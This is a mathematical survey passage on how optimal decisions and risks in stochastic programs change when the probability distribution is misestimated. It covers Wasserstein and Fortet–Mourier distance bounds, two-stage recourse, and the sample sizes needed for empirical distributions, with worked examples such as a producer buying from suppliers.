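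Römisch and Schultz (1996), in *Lipschitz Stability for Stochastic Programs with Complete Recourse*, give an example with the loss |x − ξ|, the distance the van drives from its parking spot x to a call at ξ. Let the road run from −1 to 1, and let calls come uniformly from its two outer stretches, −1 to −0.5 and 0.5 to 1. Every parking spot between −0.5 and 0.5 has half the calls on either side, so all these spots are equally good. Now let a small fraction t of the calls come uniformly from the middle stretch instead. For every t above zero, only the centre remains best, although the W1 distance between the old and new distributions is t/2. The risk has quadratic growth in this example, so a growth condition alone does not prevent the set of best spots from shrinking to a single point.

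When the risk is not convex in x, a small change in the forecast can eliminate one best decision and leave another far away, with no comparably good decision in between. *Stability Analysis of an Integrated Multistage Stochastic Programming and Markov Decision Process* (2025) contains a problem with x between 0 and 2 whose best decisions are 0 and 2. A small perturbation leaves only 2. The paper attributes this failure to the gap between the two best decisions, but it can also happen without a gap, since the investor with a mean of zero loses nearly all of an unbroken interval of best decisions.

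### Near-optimal decisions

In all these cases the lost decisions are still almost as good as the best ones. Römisch and Wets (2007), in *Stability of ε-Approximate Solutions to Convex Stochastic Programs*, therefore study the set Sε(P) of all decisions whose risk under P is at most v(P) + ε. They assume that the loss is convex in x and that X is a convex set. For small ε, and as long as D is below ε, no point of Sε(P) is further than

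(4ρ/ε)·D

from Sε(Q), and the same holds in the other direction. Here ρ is the radius of a ball around the origin that contains both sets, and D covers the decisions in a slightly larger ball. The movement is proportional to the error, and nobody has to know the growth function. This is a considerable advantage, because Römisch and Wets note that explicit growth functions are available only for some special classes of stochastic programs.

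The proof moves a decision a short way towards the best one. Take any x in Sε(P). Its risk under Q is at most v(Q) + ε + 2·D, because switching from P to Q changes both the risk of x and the optimal risk by at most D. So x may miss the tolerance under Q, but by no more than 2·D. Now move x towards the plug-in decision x̂ by a fraction λ of the way. Since the risk is convex, its excess over v(Q) shrinks by at least the same fraction, and

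λ = 2·D/(ε + 2·D)

is enough to bring it down to ε. The distance from x to x̂ is at most 2ρ, so the move is at most 2ρλ, which is less than (4ρ/ε)·D.

This argument fails without convexity. Suppose a firm has only two possible sites, and the second site's risk is exactly ε higher than the first's. Both belong to Sε(P), but an arbitrarily small error that makes the second site look worse relative to the first removes it from Sε(Q).

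The constant grows without limit as ε shrinks, so the theorem gives no bound for exact best decisions. For the investor with means of 0.01 and −0.01, the positions within a tolerance of 0.01 of the best are those from 0 to 1 under P and those from −1 to 0 under Q. These sets are a distance of 1 apart. The theorem does not apply here because D is 0.02. With a tolerance of 0.02 or more, both sets contain every position.

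The set is stable, but the investor still has to pick one position from it. Software that returns an arbitrary member could return 1 today and −1 tomorrow. The investor can avoid this by keeping the current position as long as it is near-optimal, and otherwise moving to the nearest position that is. Every member of Sε(Q) has a true excess risk of at most ε + 2·D, so choosing any of them adds at most ε to the usual bound.

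### Comparing slopes instead of risks

The growth theorem's bound is loose even for the investor. If the true mean is 0.01 and the estimated mean is 0.008, D is 0.002 and the bound on the change in position is about 0.4. The position does not change, because the estimated mean is still positive. The bound is loose because D measures how much the risks differ, while the location of the minimum depends on how much their slopes differ.

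Let ∇ℓ(x,ξ) be the gradient of the loss in x, the list of rates at which the loss changes with each component of the decision. Suppose that, for every x, the gradient is Lipschitz in ξ with constant β. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao (2020), in *Stochastic optimization with decision-dependent distributions*, a study of problems in which the distribution reacts to the decision, apply the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem to it. For a direction u of length 1, the function u·∇ℓ(x,ξ) is a single number with Lipschitz constant at most β, so its expected values under P and Q differ by at most β·W1. This holds in every direction, and therefore

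‖∇R(P,x) − ∇R(Q,x)‖ ≤ β·W1(P,Q) for every x.

Now suppose also that the true risk is strongly convex with constant α, which for a single-number decision means that its slope rises at rate α or faster as x increases. At the truly best decision x₀ the true slope is zero. At x̂ the estimated slope is zero, so the true slope there is at most β·W1 in size. A slope that changes at rate α or faster can only stay that small near x₀, and hence

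‖x̂ − x₀‖ ≤ (β/α)·W1(P,Q).

The result also holds when the decision has many components and when the best decision lies on the boundary of a convex set X. *A Regression-Based Prediction-Correction Method for Stochastic Time-Varying Optimization Problems* (2025) proves this using a 2020 theorem by Perdomo and colleagues, then applies the result to bound how far the best decision drifts as the distribution changes over time.

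The excess risk follows from the same picture. It is the area under the true slope between x₀ and x̂. The slope is at most β·W1 at x̂ and falls at rate α or faster on the way back to x₀, so the area fits inside a triangle of height β·W1 and base β·W1/α:

excess risk ≤ β²·W1²/(2α).

Halving the error in the distribution reduces this bound to a quarter. The Lipschitz constant L of the loss does not appear in it.

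The investor's original loss has β = 1 but no curvature, so α = 0 and the bound says nothing. Adding a holding cost of κx²/2 gives α = κ. The best position is then m/κ, or the nearest limit if m/κ lies outside the range from −1 to 1. With means of 0.01 and −0.01 the results are:

| Cost coefficient κ | Best position for P | Best position for Q | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.0002 |
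| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.002 |
| 0.01 | 1 | −1 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.02 |

In the first three rows, both new bounds are exact. The position has the wrong sign in every row, but when the holding cost is high, the investor holds so little that the error hardly matters.

Unlike the excess risk, the error in the optimal risk generally remains first-order. Suppose κ = 0.1, the true mean is 0.010 and the estimate is 0.011. The true optimal risk is −0.0005 and the estimated one is −0.000605, a difference of 0.000105, while the excess risk is 0.000005. An investor therefore needs a much more accurate estimate to predict how well a position will do than to choose a good one.

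Drusvyatskiy and Xiao also give a bound that does not require strong convexity: replacing P with Q changes the difference in risk between two decisions x and y by at most β·‖x − y‖·W1. They prefer this to the bound on the risk itself, which they consider far too crude for analysing algorithms, because only differences between decisions matter there. The same bound gives a condition under which the investor's position in the opening example would not change. A position at distance d from the best one has excess risk m·d, where m is the true mean. If the investor chooses that position using the forecast, its excess risk is also at most d·W1. When W1 is less than m, d must therefore be 0, so the investor still chooses the best position. In the opening example W1 was 0.02 and m was 0.01, so the bound did not rule out a change.

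### Portfolios of similar assets

In the classic portfolio problem, the investor trades off expected return against variance, and the variance term makes the loss curved. Suppose two assets have the same true mean return, a standard deviation of 20% each and a correlation of 0.99. The investor knows the variance and must divide the whole budget between them, and the loss is 1.5 times the variance minus the return. The best split is half and half. If the estimated mean of the first asset is 0.1 percentage points too high, the plug-in portfolio puts about 92% into that asset. The excess risk is only 0.0002, equivalent to a return 0.02 percentage points lower.

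The assets are such close substitutes that exchanging one for the other hardly changes the variance, so α is only 0.0012 in that direction. The bound β/α·W1 on the portfolio's movement is 0.83, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of weights, and the actual movement is 0.59.

Best and Grauer (1991) found this pattern in larger portfolios that rule out negative weights. A surprisingly small increase in the mean of one asset removed half the securities from the portfolio, while its expected return and risk hardly changed. They found that with only a budget constraint, the portfolio's mean and variance could also be extremely sensitive to such changes. This is consistent with the risk bound, because the Lipschitz constants of the losses have no common limit when the positions are unlimited. More recently, Abacan and a co-author derived bounds on the change in the weights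 that hold under any convex constraints. These bounds depend on the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are the smallest and largest variances that a weight vector of length 1 can have.

### Losses whose slope jumps

The slope argument does not cover the newsvendor problem, even though the excess risk there was quadratic in the ordering error. The slope of the newsvendor's loss with respect to the order jumps as demand passes the order, so no finite β exists, and a small W1 does not limit the difference between the slopes of the risks.

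In *Stability of Solutions for Stochastic Programs with Complete Recourse*, Römisch and Schultz (1993) study problems in which a later corrective action can make up for any shortfall. They assume that the expected cost of the correction is strongly convex, which holds, for example, if the uncertain quantity has a density bounded away from zero in the relevant region and the costs satisfy a mild condition. The total expected cost then grows at least quadratically with distance from the best decisions. They prove that these decisions are Hölder continuous in a Wasserstein distance, shifting at most in proportion to its square root.

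Römisch and Schultz (1996) recall an example showing that the exponent 1/2 cannot be improved. It works like the newsvendor's forecast that placed all demands between 75 and 85 at 85. Calls for the van come uniformly from between −0.5 and 0.5, and the estimate moves calls between −ε and 0 to −ε, and calls between 0 and ε to ε. W1 is then ε², but the firm may park at ε, which is √W1 away from the best spot, 0.

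Their remedy is to replace W1 with a distance between slopes, defined as the largest difference between the slopes of the two expected correction costs near the best decisions. If the remaining costs are quadratic and the constraints are linear, the set of best decisions moves at most in proportion to this distance. This gives no improvement in the example above, because the slope distance there is proportional to ε. The improvement is large when the estimate is a mixture that follows P with probability 1 − t and some other fixed distribution with probability t. The slopes then differ in proportion to t, so the decision moves by at most a constant times t, whereas the earlier theorem gave a bound proportional to the square root of t.

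Two distributions can have a small slope distance but very different optimal risks, because rare and distant outcomes can raise the optimal risk without moving the best decision, as they did for the newsvendor. For example, every call might come from 0 while the estimate gives probability 1/n to a call from n², where n is above 2. The slopes then differ by at most 2/n, but the optimal risk rises from 0 to n. In the investor's problem, by contrast, the optimal risk was the same under both distributions, and the decision was as wrong as it could be.

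The square root also appears in extensions of the theory. *Strong Convexity for Risk-Averse Two-Stage Models with Fixed Complete Linear Recourse* (2018) treats decision-makers who give extra weight to bad outcomes. If the objective is strongly convex with constant κ, the best decisions move by at most 2√(C·W/κ), where W is a Wasserstein-type distance and C is a constant that depends on the problem.

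Hoffhues, Römisch and Surowiec (2020), in *On Quantitative Stability in Infinite-Dimensional Optimization under Uncertainty*, let the decision be a function, such as a heat source spread over a body whose material properties are uncertain. The loss is half the squared deviation from a target state, plus α/2 times the squared size of the decision. They prove that the optimal risk changes by at most D and the best decision by at most 2√(2·D/α).

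Their abstract describes Hölder continuity as the best to be expected for the decisions, even in the most favourable setting. But the theorem gives only an upper limit, and the paper contains no example that attains it. In their application, the loss is quadratic in the decision, and they assume that the material properties and the source term are bounded and Lipschitz in the uncertain quantity. The gradient is then also Lipschitz in that quantity. The slope argument works for functions as well as numbers, so the best decision moves by at most a constant times W1. The square root comes from comparing risks rather than slopes.

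## Production planning with later corrections: two-stage programs

The newsvendor and the investor could not react once the uncertain quantity became known, but many planners can. A producer who has made too little can buy the missing units from a competitor, and a power company can start a reserve plant. In a two-stage stochastic program, the decision-maker chooses x, observes ξ, and then takes the cheapest available corrective action, called the recourse. The loss then includes the optimal value of a second optimization problem, often with thousands of variables, so we cannot read its Lipschitz constant off a formula. For linear problems, the constant comes from the dual prices of the second problem.

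### The cost of a correction

A producer makes x units today at a cost of 2 each. Tomorrow the demand d becomes known, and the producer must deliver d units. One supplier sells up to 20 units at 5 each, another sells any number at 8 each, and surplus units are worthless. If the producer buys y₁ units from the first supplier and y₂ from the second, the loss is

ℓ(x,d) = 2x + min { 5y₁ + 8y₂ : y₁ + y₂ ≥ d − x, y₁ ≤ 20, y₁ ≥ 0, y₂ ≥ 0 }.

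The general two-stage linear program has the same shape:

ℓ(x,ξ) = c·x + min { q·y : Wy = h − Tx, y ≥ 0 }.

Here q lists the prices of the corrections, h the requirements, Tx the part of the requirements that the first decision already covers, and W the contribution of each correction. Adding a variable for the unused amount turns an inequality into an equation. The prices q, the requirements h and the matrix T may depend on ξ, each as a linear function plus a constant. The matrix W is the same in every scenario, which is called fixed recourse.

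### Dual prices as the Lipschitz constant

Write t = h − Tx for the requirement that remains after the first decision. By linear programming duality, the lowest cost of meeting it equals

max { π·t : Wᵀπ ≤ q }.

The entries of the vector π are prices, one for each requirement. The condition Wᵀπ ≤ q means that the value of each correction's contribution at these prices is at most its cost.

Suppose that only the requirement changes, from t to t′. Let π be the best price vector for t, so that the cost of meeting t is π·t. The same π satisfies the condition for t′ too, since neither W nor q has changed, so the cost of meeting t′ is at least π·t′. Therefore

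cost(t) − cost(t′) ≤ π·(t − t′) ≤ ‖π‖·‖t − t′‖,

and exchanging t and t′ gives the same limit for the opposite difference. The Lipschitz constant is the largest length that an optimal dual price vector can have. Peyrouset and Tran prove this under the assumption that the whole set of admissible price vectors is bounded.

For the producer, the dual has a price π for a delivered unit and a charge σ for each unit of the cheap supplier's quota. It maximizes π·(d − x) − 20σ subject to π − σ ≤ 5 and π ≤ 8, with neither variable negative. The charge σ can be arbitrarily large, so this set is not bounded. It has only three corners, however, and whenever the cost is finite some corner is optimal. The corners (π, σ) are (0, 0), (5, 0) and (8, 3), and they give the correction cost as the largest of three expressions:

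0, 5·(d − x) and 8·(d − x) − 60.

If only demand is uncertain, L is the highest price of a delivered unit, which is 8. If the cheap supplier's quota is also uncertain, L is the length of the vector (8, 3), about 8.5.

The matrix T also affects the constant. Suppose a random fraction of the x units fails inspection. An error of one percentage point in that fraction changes the number of good units by 0.01·x and the loss by up to 0.08·x. The constant grows with x, so a single constant for all x exists only if production has an upper limit. With at most 100 units, an error of one percentage point changes the loss by at most 8.

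The bound can be quite loose. If demand is uniform between 0 and 100, the producer does best to make 67.5 units, and the optimal risk is 163.75. If the forecast is ten units too high, the producer makes 77.5 units and expects a risk of 183.75. The optimal risks differ by 20, while L·W1 is 80, and the excess risk from making 77.5 units is only 4. The difference is 20 because the dual price of a delivered unit averages 2 at the best production level. If it averaged more, making another unit for 2 would lower the risk. Shifting the whole distribution changes the optimal risk by the size of the shift times this average price, whereas the bound multiplies every shift by the highest price, 8.

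Peyrouset and Tran apply the same reasoning to power plants. The first decision fixes which generating units run in each hour. Once demand is known, the operator sets their output and cuts off any customers it cannot serve, at a penalty. The dual price for an hour is the marginal value of electricity in that hour, and the penalty for unserved demand caps it. If π̄ₜ bounds the size of the price in hour t, two demand scenarios D and D′ differ in cost by at most the sum over all hours of π̄ₜ·|Dₜ − Dₜ′|. An error of one megawatt can therefore change the cost more in an hour with high prices. The bound still holds although the first decision consists of yes-or-no choices, because the argument compares different values of ξ for the same x. Whole-unit choices among the corrections, however, can make the loss jump as ξ changes.

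### Two assumptions about the corrections

The duality argument works only if the second optimization has a finite optimal value for every allowed x and every possible ξ. This condition can fail in two ways.

Sometimes there may be no correction that meets the demand. Suppose the supplier who charges 8 closes, so that the producer can buy at most 20 units. The forecast puts demand at 70 for certain, but in truth it is 100 with probability 0.001, so the distance W1 is only 0.03. Relying on the forecast, the producer makes 70 units and expects a risk of 140, but with probability 0.001 it cannot fulfil the contract and the loss is infinite. Under the true distribution the producer must make at least 80 units, and the optimal risk is 160.1. Even as the probability of the high demand approaches zero, the optimal risk stays at least 20 above the 140 predicted from the forecast. This cannot happen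 under relatively complete recourse, which means that for every allowed decision and every possible scenario, some correction meets the requirements. If the supplier who charges 8 stays open, the condition holds, and making 70 units has a true risk of 140.18.

The corrections may also be too profitable. If the producer could buy units at 8 and resell them at 9, the profit would be unlimited and the loss would be −∞. With a resale price s and a single purchase price p, the dual prices are those between s and p, so there are none when s exceeds p. Rachev and Römisch therefore also require dual feasibility, meaning that for every possible ξ at least one price vector π satisfies Wᵀπ ≤ q. Both conditions must hold in every possible scenario, so they restrict the estimated distribution as well as the true one. If the purchase price is 8 and the estimate gives any positive probability to a resale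 price of 9, its optimal risk is −∞.

### Uncertain demands or uncertain prices

If the prices q are known, only the demands and the matrix T are uncertain, and the set of allowed decisions is bounded, the dual prices give one Lipschitz constant for all allowed decisions. The risk bound then holds with W1.

The correction cost is also Lipschitz if only the prices are uncertain. The set of possible corrections is then the same in every scenario, so the best purchase plan y for prices q is also possible at prices q′. It costs q′·y at those prices, and the cheapest plan costs no more. The correction costs therefore differ by at most ‖y‖·‖q − q′‖, where y is the best plan for one of the two price lists. The Lipschitz constant L is thus a limit on the quantities bought. If the producer must deliver 100 units, has made none, and does not know the two suppliers' prices, then L is 100, since the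 cheapest plan might be to buy all 100 units from one supplier.

Römisch's handbook chapter covers both cases in a single corollary. The optimal risk changes by at most a constant times W1 if the two distributions are close enough and have finite average size.

### Uncertain demands and prices together

When prices and demands both vary, neither argument provides a fixed constant, because the purchase prices that limit the dual prices and the demand that limits the purchases are both random. Consider a single supplier and a producer with no stock, so that the loss is the price times the demand. If the pair (price, demand) moves from (1, 10) to (2, 20), the loss rises from 10 to 40, an increase of 30. If it moves from (10, 100) to (11, 110), a step of the same length, the loss rises from 1,000 to 1,210, an increase of 210. The steepest rate at which the loss changes near a given pair equals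 the length of the pair, so it grows without limit as the pair gets longer.

A small W1 therefore does not guarantee a small error in the optimal risk. Suppose the severity of a cold spell, ξ, determines both demand, which is ξ units, and the price, which is ξ per unit. Making a unit in advance still costs 2. Cold spells never actually occur, so the true optimal risk is 0, but the estimate includes a spell of severity 100 with probability 1 in 10,000. Under the estimate, making one unit in advance would save 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01 on average, far less than it costs, so the producer makes nothing and the estimated risk is 100 × 100 × 0.0001 = 1. The distance W1 is 0.01. With a severity of 1,000 and a probability of 1 in a million, the estimated risk is again 1, but W1 is 0.001. Repeatedly making the spell ten times as severe and one hundredth as likely takes W1 to zero, while the error in the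 optimal risk stays at 1.

### Distances for losses that grow steeper

Since the loss is steeper far from the origin, an appropriate distance must charge more for moving probability there. The Fortet–Mourier distance of order p does this. It is the largest difference in expected value between P and Q over all functions f that satisfy

|f(ξ) − f(ξ′)| ≤ max{1, ‖ξ‖, ‖ξ′‖}ᵖ⁻¹·‖ξ − ξ′‖ for every pair of values ξ and ξ′.

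Robert Fortet and Edith Mourier introduced distances of this type in 1953. For p = 1 the first factor disappears, and the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem makes the distance equal to W1. For p = 2, written ζ2 here, the test functions may be as steep as the distance from the origin. When ξ is a single number, there is again an explicit formula:

ζ2(P,Q) = ∫ max{1, |t|}·|F(t) − G(t)| dt.

This is the area between the cumulative distribution functions, as for W1, except that the area at positions t with |t| > 1 is weighted by |t|.

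The distance ζ2 also has a transport version, which Römisch uses in lecture slides from 2007. Moving a unit of probability from 0 to 10 in one trip costs 10 × 10 = 100, because the highest rate along the way applies to the whole trip. With a stop at 5, it costs 5 × 5 + 10 × 5 = 75. With more and more stops, the cost falls toward 50.5, which is also the value in the integral formula. ζ2 is the least average cost over all couplings when each movement can include any number of stops. Unlike W1, it depends on the choice of origin. Moving a unit of probability from 100 to 101 costs 100.5, while moving it from 0 to 1 costs 1.

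Rachev and Römisch show that the losses of two-stage programs with fixed recourse fit this pattern. By a 1969 result of David Walkup and Roger Wets, the possible combinations of prices and requirements fall into finitely many regions, and within each region the correction cost is a fixed combination of products of a price and a requirement. The loss is then at most quadratic in ξ on each region. To compare two values of ξ, Rachev and Römisch cut the straight line between them wherever it crosses from one region into another, bound the change on each piece, and add up the pieces. For all decisions x of size at most r, they obtain

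|ℓ(x,ξ) − ℓ(x,ξ′)| ≤ L·r·max{1, ‖ξ‖, ‖ξ′‖}·‖ξ − ξ′‖.

Their stability theorem for two-stage programs follows. It assumes relatively complete recourse, dual feasibility, a finite average of ‖ξ‖² under P, and a bounded, nonempty set of truly best decisions. There are then constants L and δ such that

|v(P) − v(Q)| ≤ L·ζ2(P,Q) whenever ζ2(P,Q) < δ.

L·ζ2 and the growth function of the risk determine a bound on the distance from the plug-in decisions to the truly best ones, in the same way as before.

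In the cold-spell example, the loss from buying is ξ·max(ξ − x, 0). Its slope in ξ is never more than 2ξ, so the bound holds with L = 2 for all estimates. With a severity of 100 and a probability of 1 in 10,000, ζ2 is 0.50005 and the bound is 1.0001, while the actual error is 1.

### A W1 bound that does not follow

Peyrouset and Tran state as a corollary that, under the conditions of Rachev and Römisch's two-stage theorem, the optimal risk changes by at most L·Wp for every p ≥ 1. The corollary is wrong for programs in which prices and demands are both random. Its derivation assumes that the theorem's bound uses the first-order distance, which equals W1 and is therefore at most Wp, but the bound uses the second-order distance. The cold-spell example satisfies every condition of the theorem, yet no constant L makes the bound L·W1 hold for it. They make the same mistake later in the paper,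 where they quote the correct inequality for the loss, with the factor max{1, ‖ξ‖, ‖ξ′‖}, and then omit that factor in the next step.

The W1 bound is correct when only prices or only demands are random. It is also correct when all scenarios lie within a known distance M ≥ 1 of the origin, because the factor is then at most M and ζ2 ≤ M·W1. In this case, the constant in the bound grows with M.

The error does not affect the main theorem of Peyrouset and Tran, which can be used to correct it. The theorem allows c(ξ,ξ′) to be any symmetric measure of how different two scenarios are, even if it is not a distance. If replacing ξ′ by ξ raises the loss of every decision by at most β·c(ξ,ξ′), the optimal risks differ by at most β times the least average value of c over all couplings. The proof is the coupling argument for W1 with c in place of the norm. Choosing c(ξ,ξ′) = max{1, ‖ξ‖, ‖ξ′‖}·‖ξ −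 ξ′‖ restores the missing factor and gives a valid bound, which is somewhat weaker than the one with ζ2 because it does not allow intermediate stops.

### Comparison with the W2 bound

An older bound uses W2. Römisch and Schultz (1991), in *Stability Analysis for Stochastic Programs*, considered losses whose slope grows at most in proportion to ‖ξ‖. For any coupling, the difference in expected loss is then at most

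L₀·E[ max(‖ξ‖, ‖ξ′‖)·‖ξ − ξ′‖ ],

and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the expected value by

√E[max(‖ξ‖, ‖ξ′‖)²] · √E‖ξ − ξ′‖².

For the coupling with the smallest average squared gap, the second root equals W2. The first root stays bounded for all estimates near P, so a constant can replace it in the bound. Römisch and Schultz conclude that the optimal risk changes by at most a constant times W2. They also note that if the slope grows faster than linearly, the bound needs Wp with p above 2.

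By the same inequality, ζ2 is at most a constant times W2 near P, so the newer theorem implies the older one. Rachev and Römisch give an example in which ζ2 shrinks much faster. Let the truth be ξ = 0 and let the estimate put probability 1/n on a value a that grows slowly with n. Then

ζ2 = (a² + 1)/(2n) and W2 = a/√n.

Reading ξ as the severity of the cold spell and choosing a as the fourth root of n gives these figures:

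| Probability of the spell | Severity | Change in optimal risk | W1 | ζ2 | W2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10⁴ | 10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.00505 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10⁸ | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.00005 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 10¹² | 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.000000001 | 0.0000005 | 0.001 |

The change in optimal risk is about twice ζ2 in every row. It is 10, 100 and 1,000 times W1, so no constant multiple of W1 can bound it. It is 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 times W2, so a bound proportional to W2 is valid but increasingly loose. An analyst who used W2 to decide how finely to approximate the distribution would ask for much more precision than the producer needs.

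### A rare but extreme demand

Even with a fixed price, a rare extreme can keep the optimal risks apart if the two distributions are close only in a weaker sense. In Römisch's example, the loss is max(ξ − x, 0), the cost of buying a shortfall at a price of 1, with x between −1 and 1. (A negative x can stand for units already promised to other customers.) The true demand is 0, but the estimate puts probability 1/n on a demand of n², as in the earlier example of the van's calls.

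Under the truth, every x from 0 to 1 is best and the optimal risk is 0. Under the estimate the only best decision is x = 1, and the optimal risk is

(n² − 1)/n = n − 1/n.

For n = 10 it is 9.9. For n = 100 it is 99.99, although the estimate agrees with the truth in 99 cases out of 100. W1 is n²/n = n, so the risk bound with L = 1 is nearly exact.

The estimates nevertheless converge weakly to P, which is the most common kind of convergence in probability theory. This means that the expected value of every bounded continuous function f converges to its expected value under P. If f never exceeds 5 in size, for example, a probability of 1/n can change its expected value by at most 10/n, however large the extreme demand is. The loss max(ξ − x, 0) is not bounded, so weak convergence does not control its expected value. If the extreme demand is n instead of n², the optimal risk approaches 1 rather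 than growing, but the true value is still 0, and W1 is 1 for every n.

Convergence in W1 means weak convergence plus convergence of the average size ‖ξ‖. Convergence in ζ2 also requires the average of ‖ξ‖² to converge. In Römisch's example, the average size is n under the nth estimated distribution and 0 under the true one, so W1 does not go to zero. In the example with cold spells of severity 100 and 1,000, the average size converges and W1 goes to zero, but the average square stays at 1, so ζ2 does not.

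### From continuity to error bounds

Researchers in the 1980s first asked whether the optimal risk converges when the distributions do. Dupačová's survey *Stability and sensitivity-analysis for stochastic programming* (1990) gives two motives for the work, incomplete information about the true distribution and the development of algorithms. One line of research, to which Dupačová contributed, described the distribution by a few parameters, such as a mean and a variance, and differentiated the best decision with respect to them. This requires the risk to have second derivatives that vary smoothly. Römisch and Schultz give a simple case in which they do not in *Distribution sensitivity in stochastic programming* (1991). The loss is |x − ξ|, ξ is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, and the best decision is x = 0. The second derivative of the risk there is twice the density, so it equals 2. If the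 estimated densities dip to zero at 0 within an ever narrower notch, the estimates converge weakly to the true distribution, but the second derivative at 0 is 0 for every estimate.

In 1987 Peter Kall, and separately Stephen Robinson and Roger Wets, proved continuity for general distributions. Robinson and Wets showed that optimal risks converge under weak convergence if the losses are uniformly integrable, meaning that the expected loss from values of ξ beyond a cutoff shrinks to zero as the cutoff grows, uniformly over the distributions in the sequence. This condition excludes Römisch's rare extreme, where for large n a demand beyond any given limit contributes almost the whole risk. Such theorems establish convergence but do not give the size of the error for a given estimate.

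The first error bounds measured the estimate with the bounded Lipschitz distance, whose test functions are limited in both slope and size, and which therefore corresponds exactly to weak convergence. Römisch and Anton Wakolbinger obtained such bounds for optimal risks in 1987, and Römisch and Schultz extended them to quadratic correction costs and to the best decisions. They consider only distributions for which the average of ‖ξ‖²ᵖ is at most some fixed K, where p is greater than 1. If β is the bounded Lipschitz distance from P to the estimate, the optimal risk changes by at most a constant times

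β^(1 − 1/p).

The exponent 1 − 1/p comes from cases like the rare cold spell. A spell of severity a with probability 1/n has β of order 1/n and raises the optimal risk by a²/n. The limit K requires a²ᵖ/n ≤ K, so a² can be as large as (K·n)^(1/p), and the change in risk can reach K^(1/p)·(1/n)^(1 − 1/p). The exponent in the bound therefore cannot be improved. With p = 2, an error of 0.0001 in the distribution can change the optimal risk by an amount of order 0.01, as in the first row of the table. If all scenarios lie in a bounded region, the exponent is 1.

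The W2 bound, which Römisch and Schultz published in the same year, is proportional to W2, with no exponent, and requires only that ‖ξ‖² have a finite average. W2 is also easier to estimate in particular cases. Both results started from an existing distance and looked for conditions that made the program stable. In 2002, Rachev and Römisch started instead from the problem-based distance D, which led them to a different distance for two-stage programs than in the earlier work.

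The same approach also works when W is random. Suppose each unit the producer buys arrives with a random amount of packaging, which must go to a disposal firm at a random fee. The disposal cost is the product of three uncertain quantities, the shortfall, the amount of packaging per unit and the fee, so the slope of the loss can grow with the square of ‖ξ‖. The matching distance is the Fortet–Mourier distance of order 3. Römisch and Wets extended the theory to two-stage programs with random recourse. According to Römisch's slides, the set of admissible dual prices must be bounded in each scenario and must not change too quickly as ξ changes.

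## Learning the distribution from a sample

The bounds for the newsvendor, the investor and the producer take the distance between P and Q as given. In practice, the analyst usually builds Q from a record of past values, whose length largely determines the distance. Suppose the record holds N independent observations from P, each a list of m numbers, such as one day's demand in m shops. The empirical distribution puts probability 1/N on each observation. With this Q, the estimated risk of a decision is its average loss over the record, and minimizing that average is called sample average approximation. Kleywegt and Shapiro, in *The Sample Average Approximation Method for Stochastic Discrete Optimization*, apply it to problems where a computer generates the observations because the exact expected value is too hard to calculate.

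The number of observations that makes W1 small grows steeply with m. The optimal risk usually needs far fewer.

### How fast W1 shrinks

If ξ is a single number in an interval of length A, the rate follows from the area formula. At each point t, the share of observations at or below t has mean F(t) and standard deviation √(F(t)·(1 − F(t))/N), which is at most 1/(2√N). The average gap between the two cumulative distribution functions at t is no larger than this standard deviation. Adding up the gaps over the interval gives

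average W1 ≤ A/(2√N).

Four times as many observations halve this bound.

With more dimensions, the standard proof corrects the empirical distribution in steps from coarse to fine. Take a cube of side 1 and halve all its sides k times, which gives 2^(mk) cells of side 2^(−k). The share of observations in each cell differs a little from the cell's true probability. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, bound the average of the sum of these differences over all cells by √(2^(mk)/N). The correction moves that much probability over a distance of about one cell side, so step k costs about

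2^(−k)·√(2^(mk)/N) = 2^((m/2 − 1)k)/√N.

The procedure stops when there are about as many cells as observations, because the probability left inside a cell then has to move at most about one cell side, or N^(−1/m). For m = 1, each step adds less transport distance than the one before, and the total is about 1/√N. For m = 2, every step adds about the same amount, and since there are about log N steps, the total is about (log N)/√N. For m of 3 or more, the finest step adds the most, and the total is about N^(−1/m).

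Richard Dudley proved the rate N^(−1/m) for bounded regions in 1969. Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, extended it to unbounded distributions whose tails are not too heavy, but did not give the constants. Fournier (2022), in *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance*, then worked them out, because applied scientists seemed to need them. For distributions on a cube of side 1, with distance measured by the largest difference in any one component, his bounds are:

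| Dimension m | Bound on the average W1 | Value at N = 10,000 | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.42/N^(1/2) | 0.024 | 4 times |
| 2 | (0.73·ln N + 1)/N^(1/2) | 0.077 | about 5 times |
| 3 | 3.72/N^(1/3) | 0.17 | 8 times |
| 4 | 2.45/N^(1/4) | 0.25 | 16 times |
| 6 | 1.94/N^(1/6) | 0.42 | 64 times |
| 10 | 1.81/N^(1/10) | 0.72 | 1,024 times |

The constants are larger than necessary (for m = 1 the calculation above gives 0.5 instead of 2.42), but the exponents are right. For Euclidean distance on a ball of diameter 1 in ten dimensions, Fournier's constant is 5.73. No two points of the ball are more than 1 apart, so the bound is informative only above about 38 million observations.

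Replacing one of the N observations changes W1 by at most the diameter of the region divided by N, and Weed and Bach use this kind of stability to prove that W1 for a single sample is usually close to its average. In a region of diameter 1 with N = 10,000, W1 exceeds its average by more than 0.0123 with probability at most 5%. Analysts also use such results to set the safety margin of robust models.

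### A limit for any N points

A better choice of points would not avoid the slow rate. Let P be uniform on a ball of diameter 1 in m dimensions, and let Q be any distribution on N points. The balls of radius r around these points cover at most a fraction N·(2r)^m of the large ball. So ξ is further than r from every point with probability at least 1 − N·(2r)^m. Integrating this probability from r = 0 to the radius where it reaches zero shows that the average distance from ξ to the nearest point is at least

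m/(m + 1) · 1/(2·N^(1/m)).

Every coupling pairs ξ with one of the N points, so W1 is at least the expected distance from ξ to the nearest point. For m = 10 and N = 10,000, this lower bound is 0.18, and it falls to 0.09 only at about ten million points. Weed and Bach give a general version of this argument, adapted from Dudley. It applies even to points chosen optimally with full knowledge of P.

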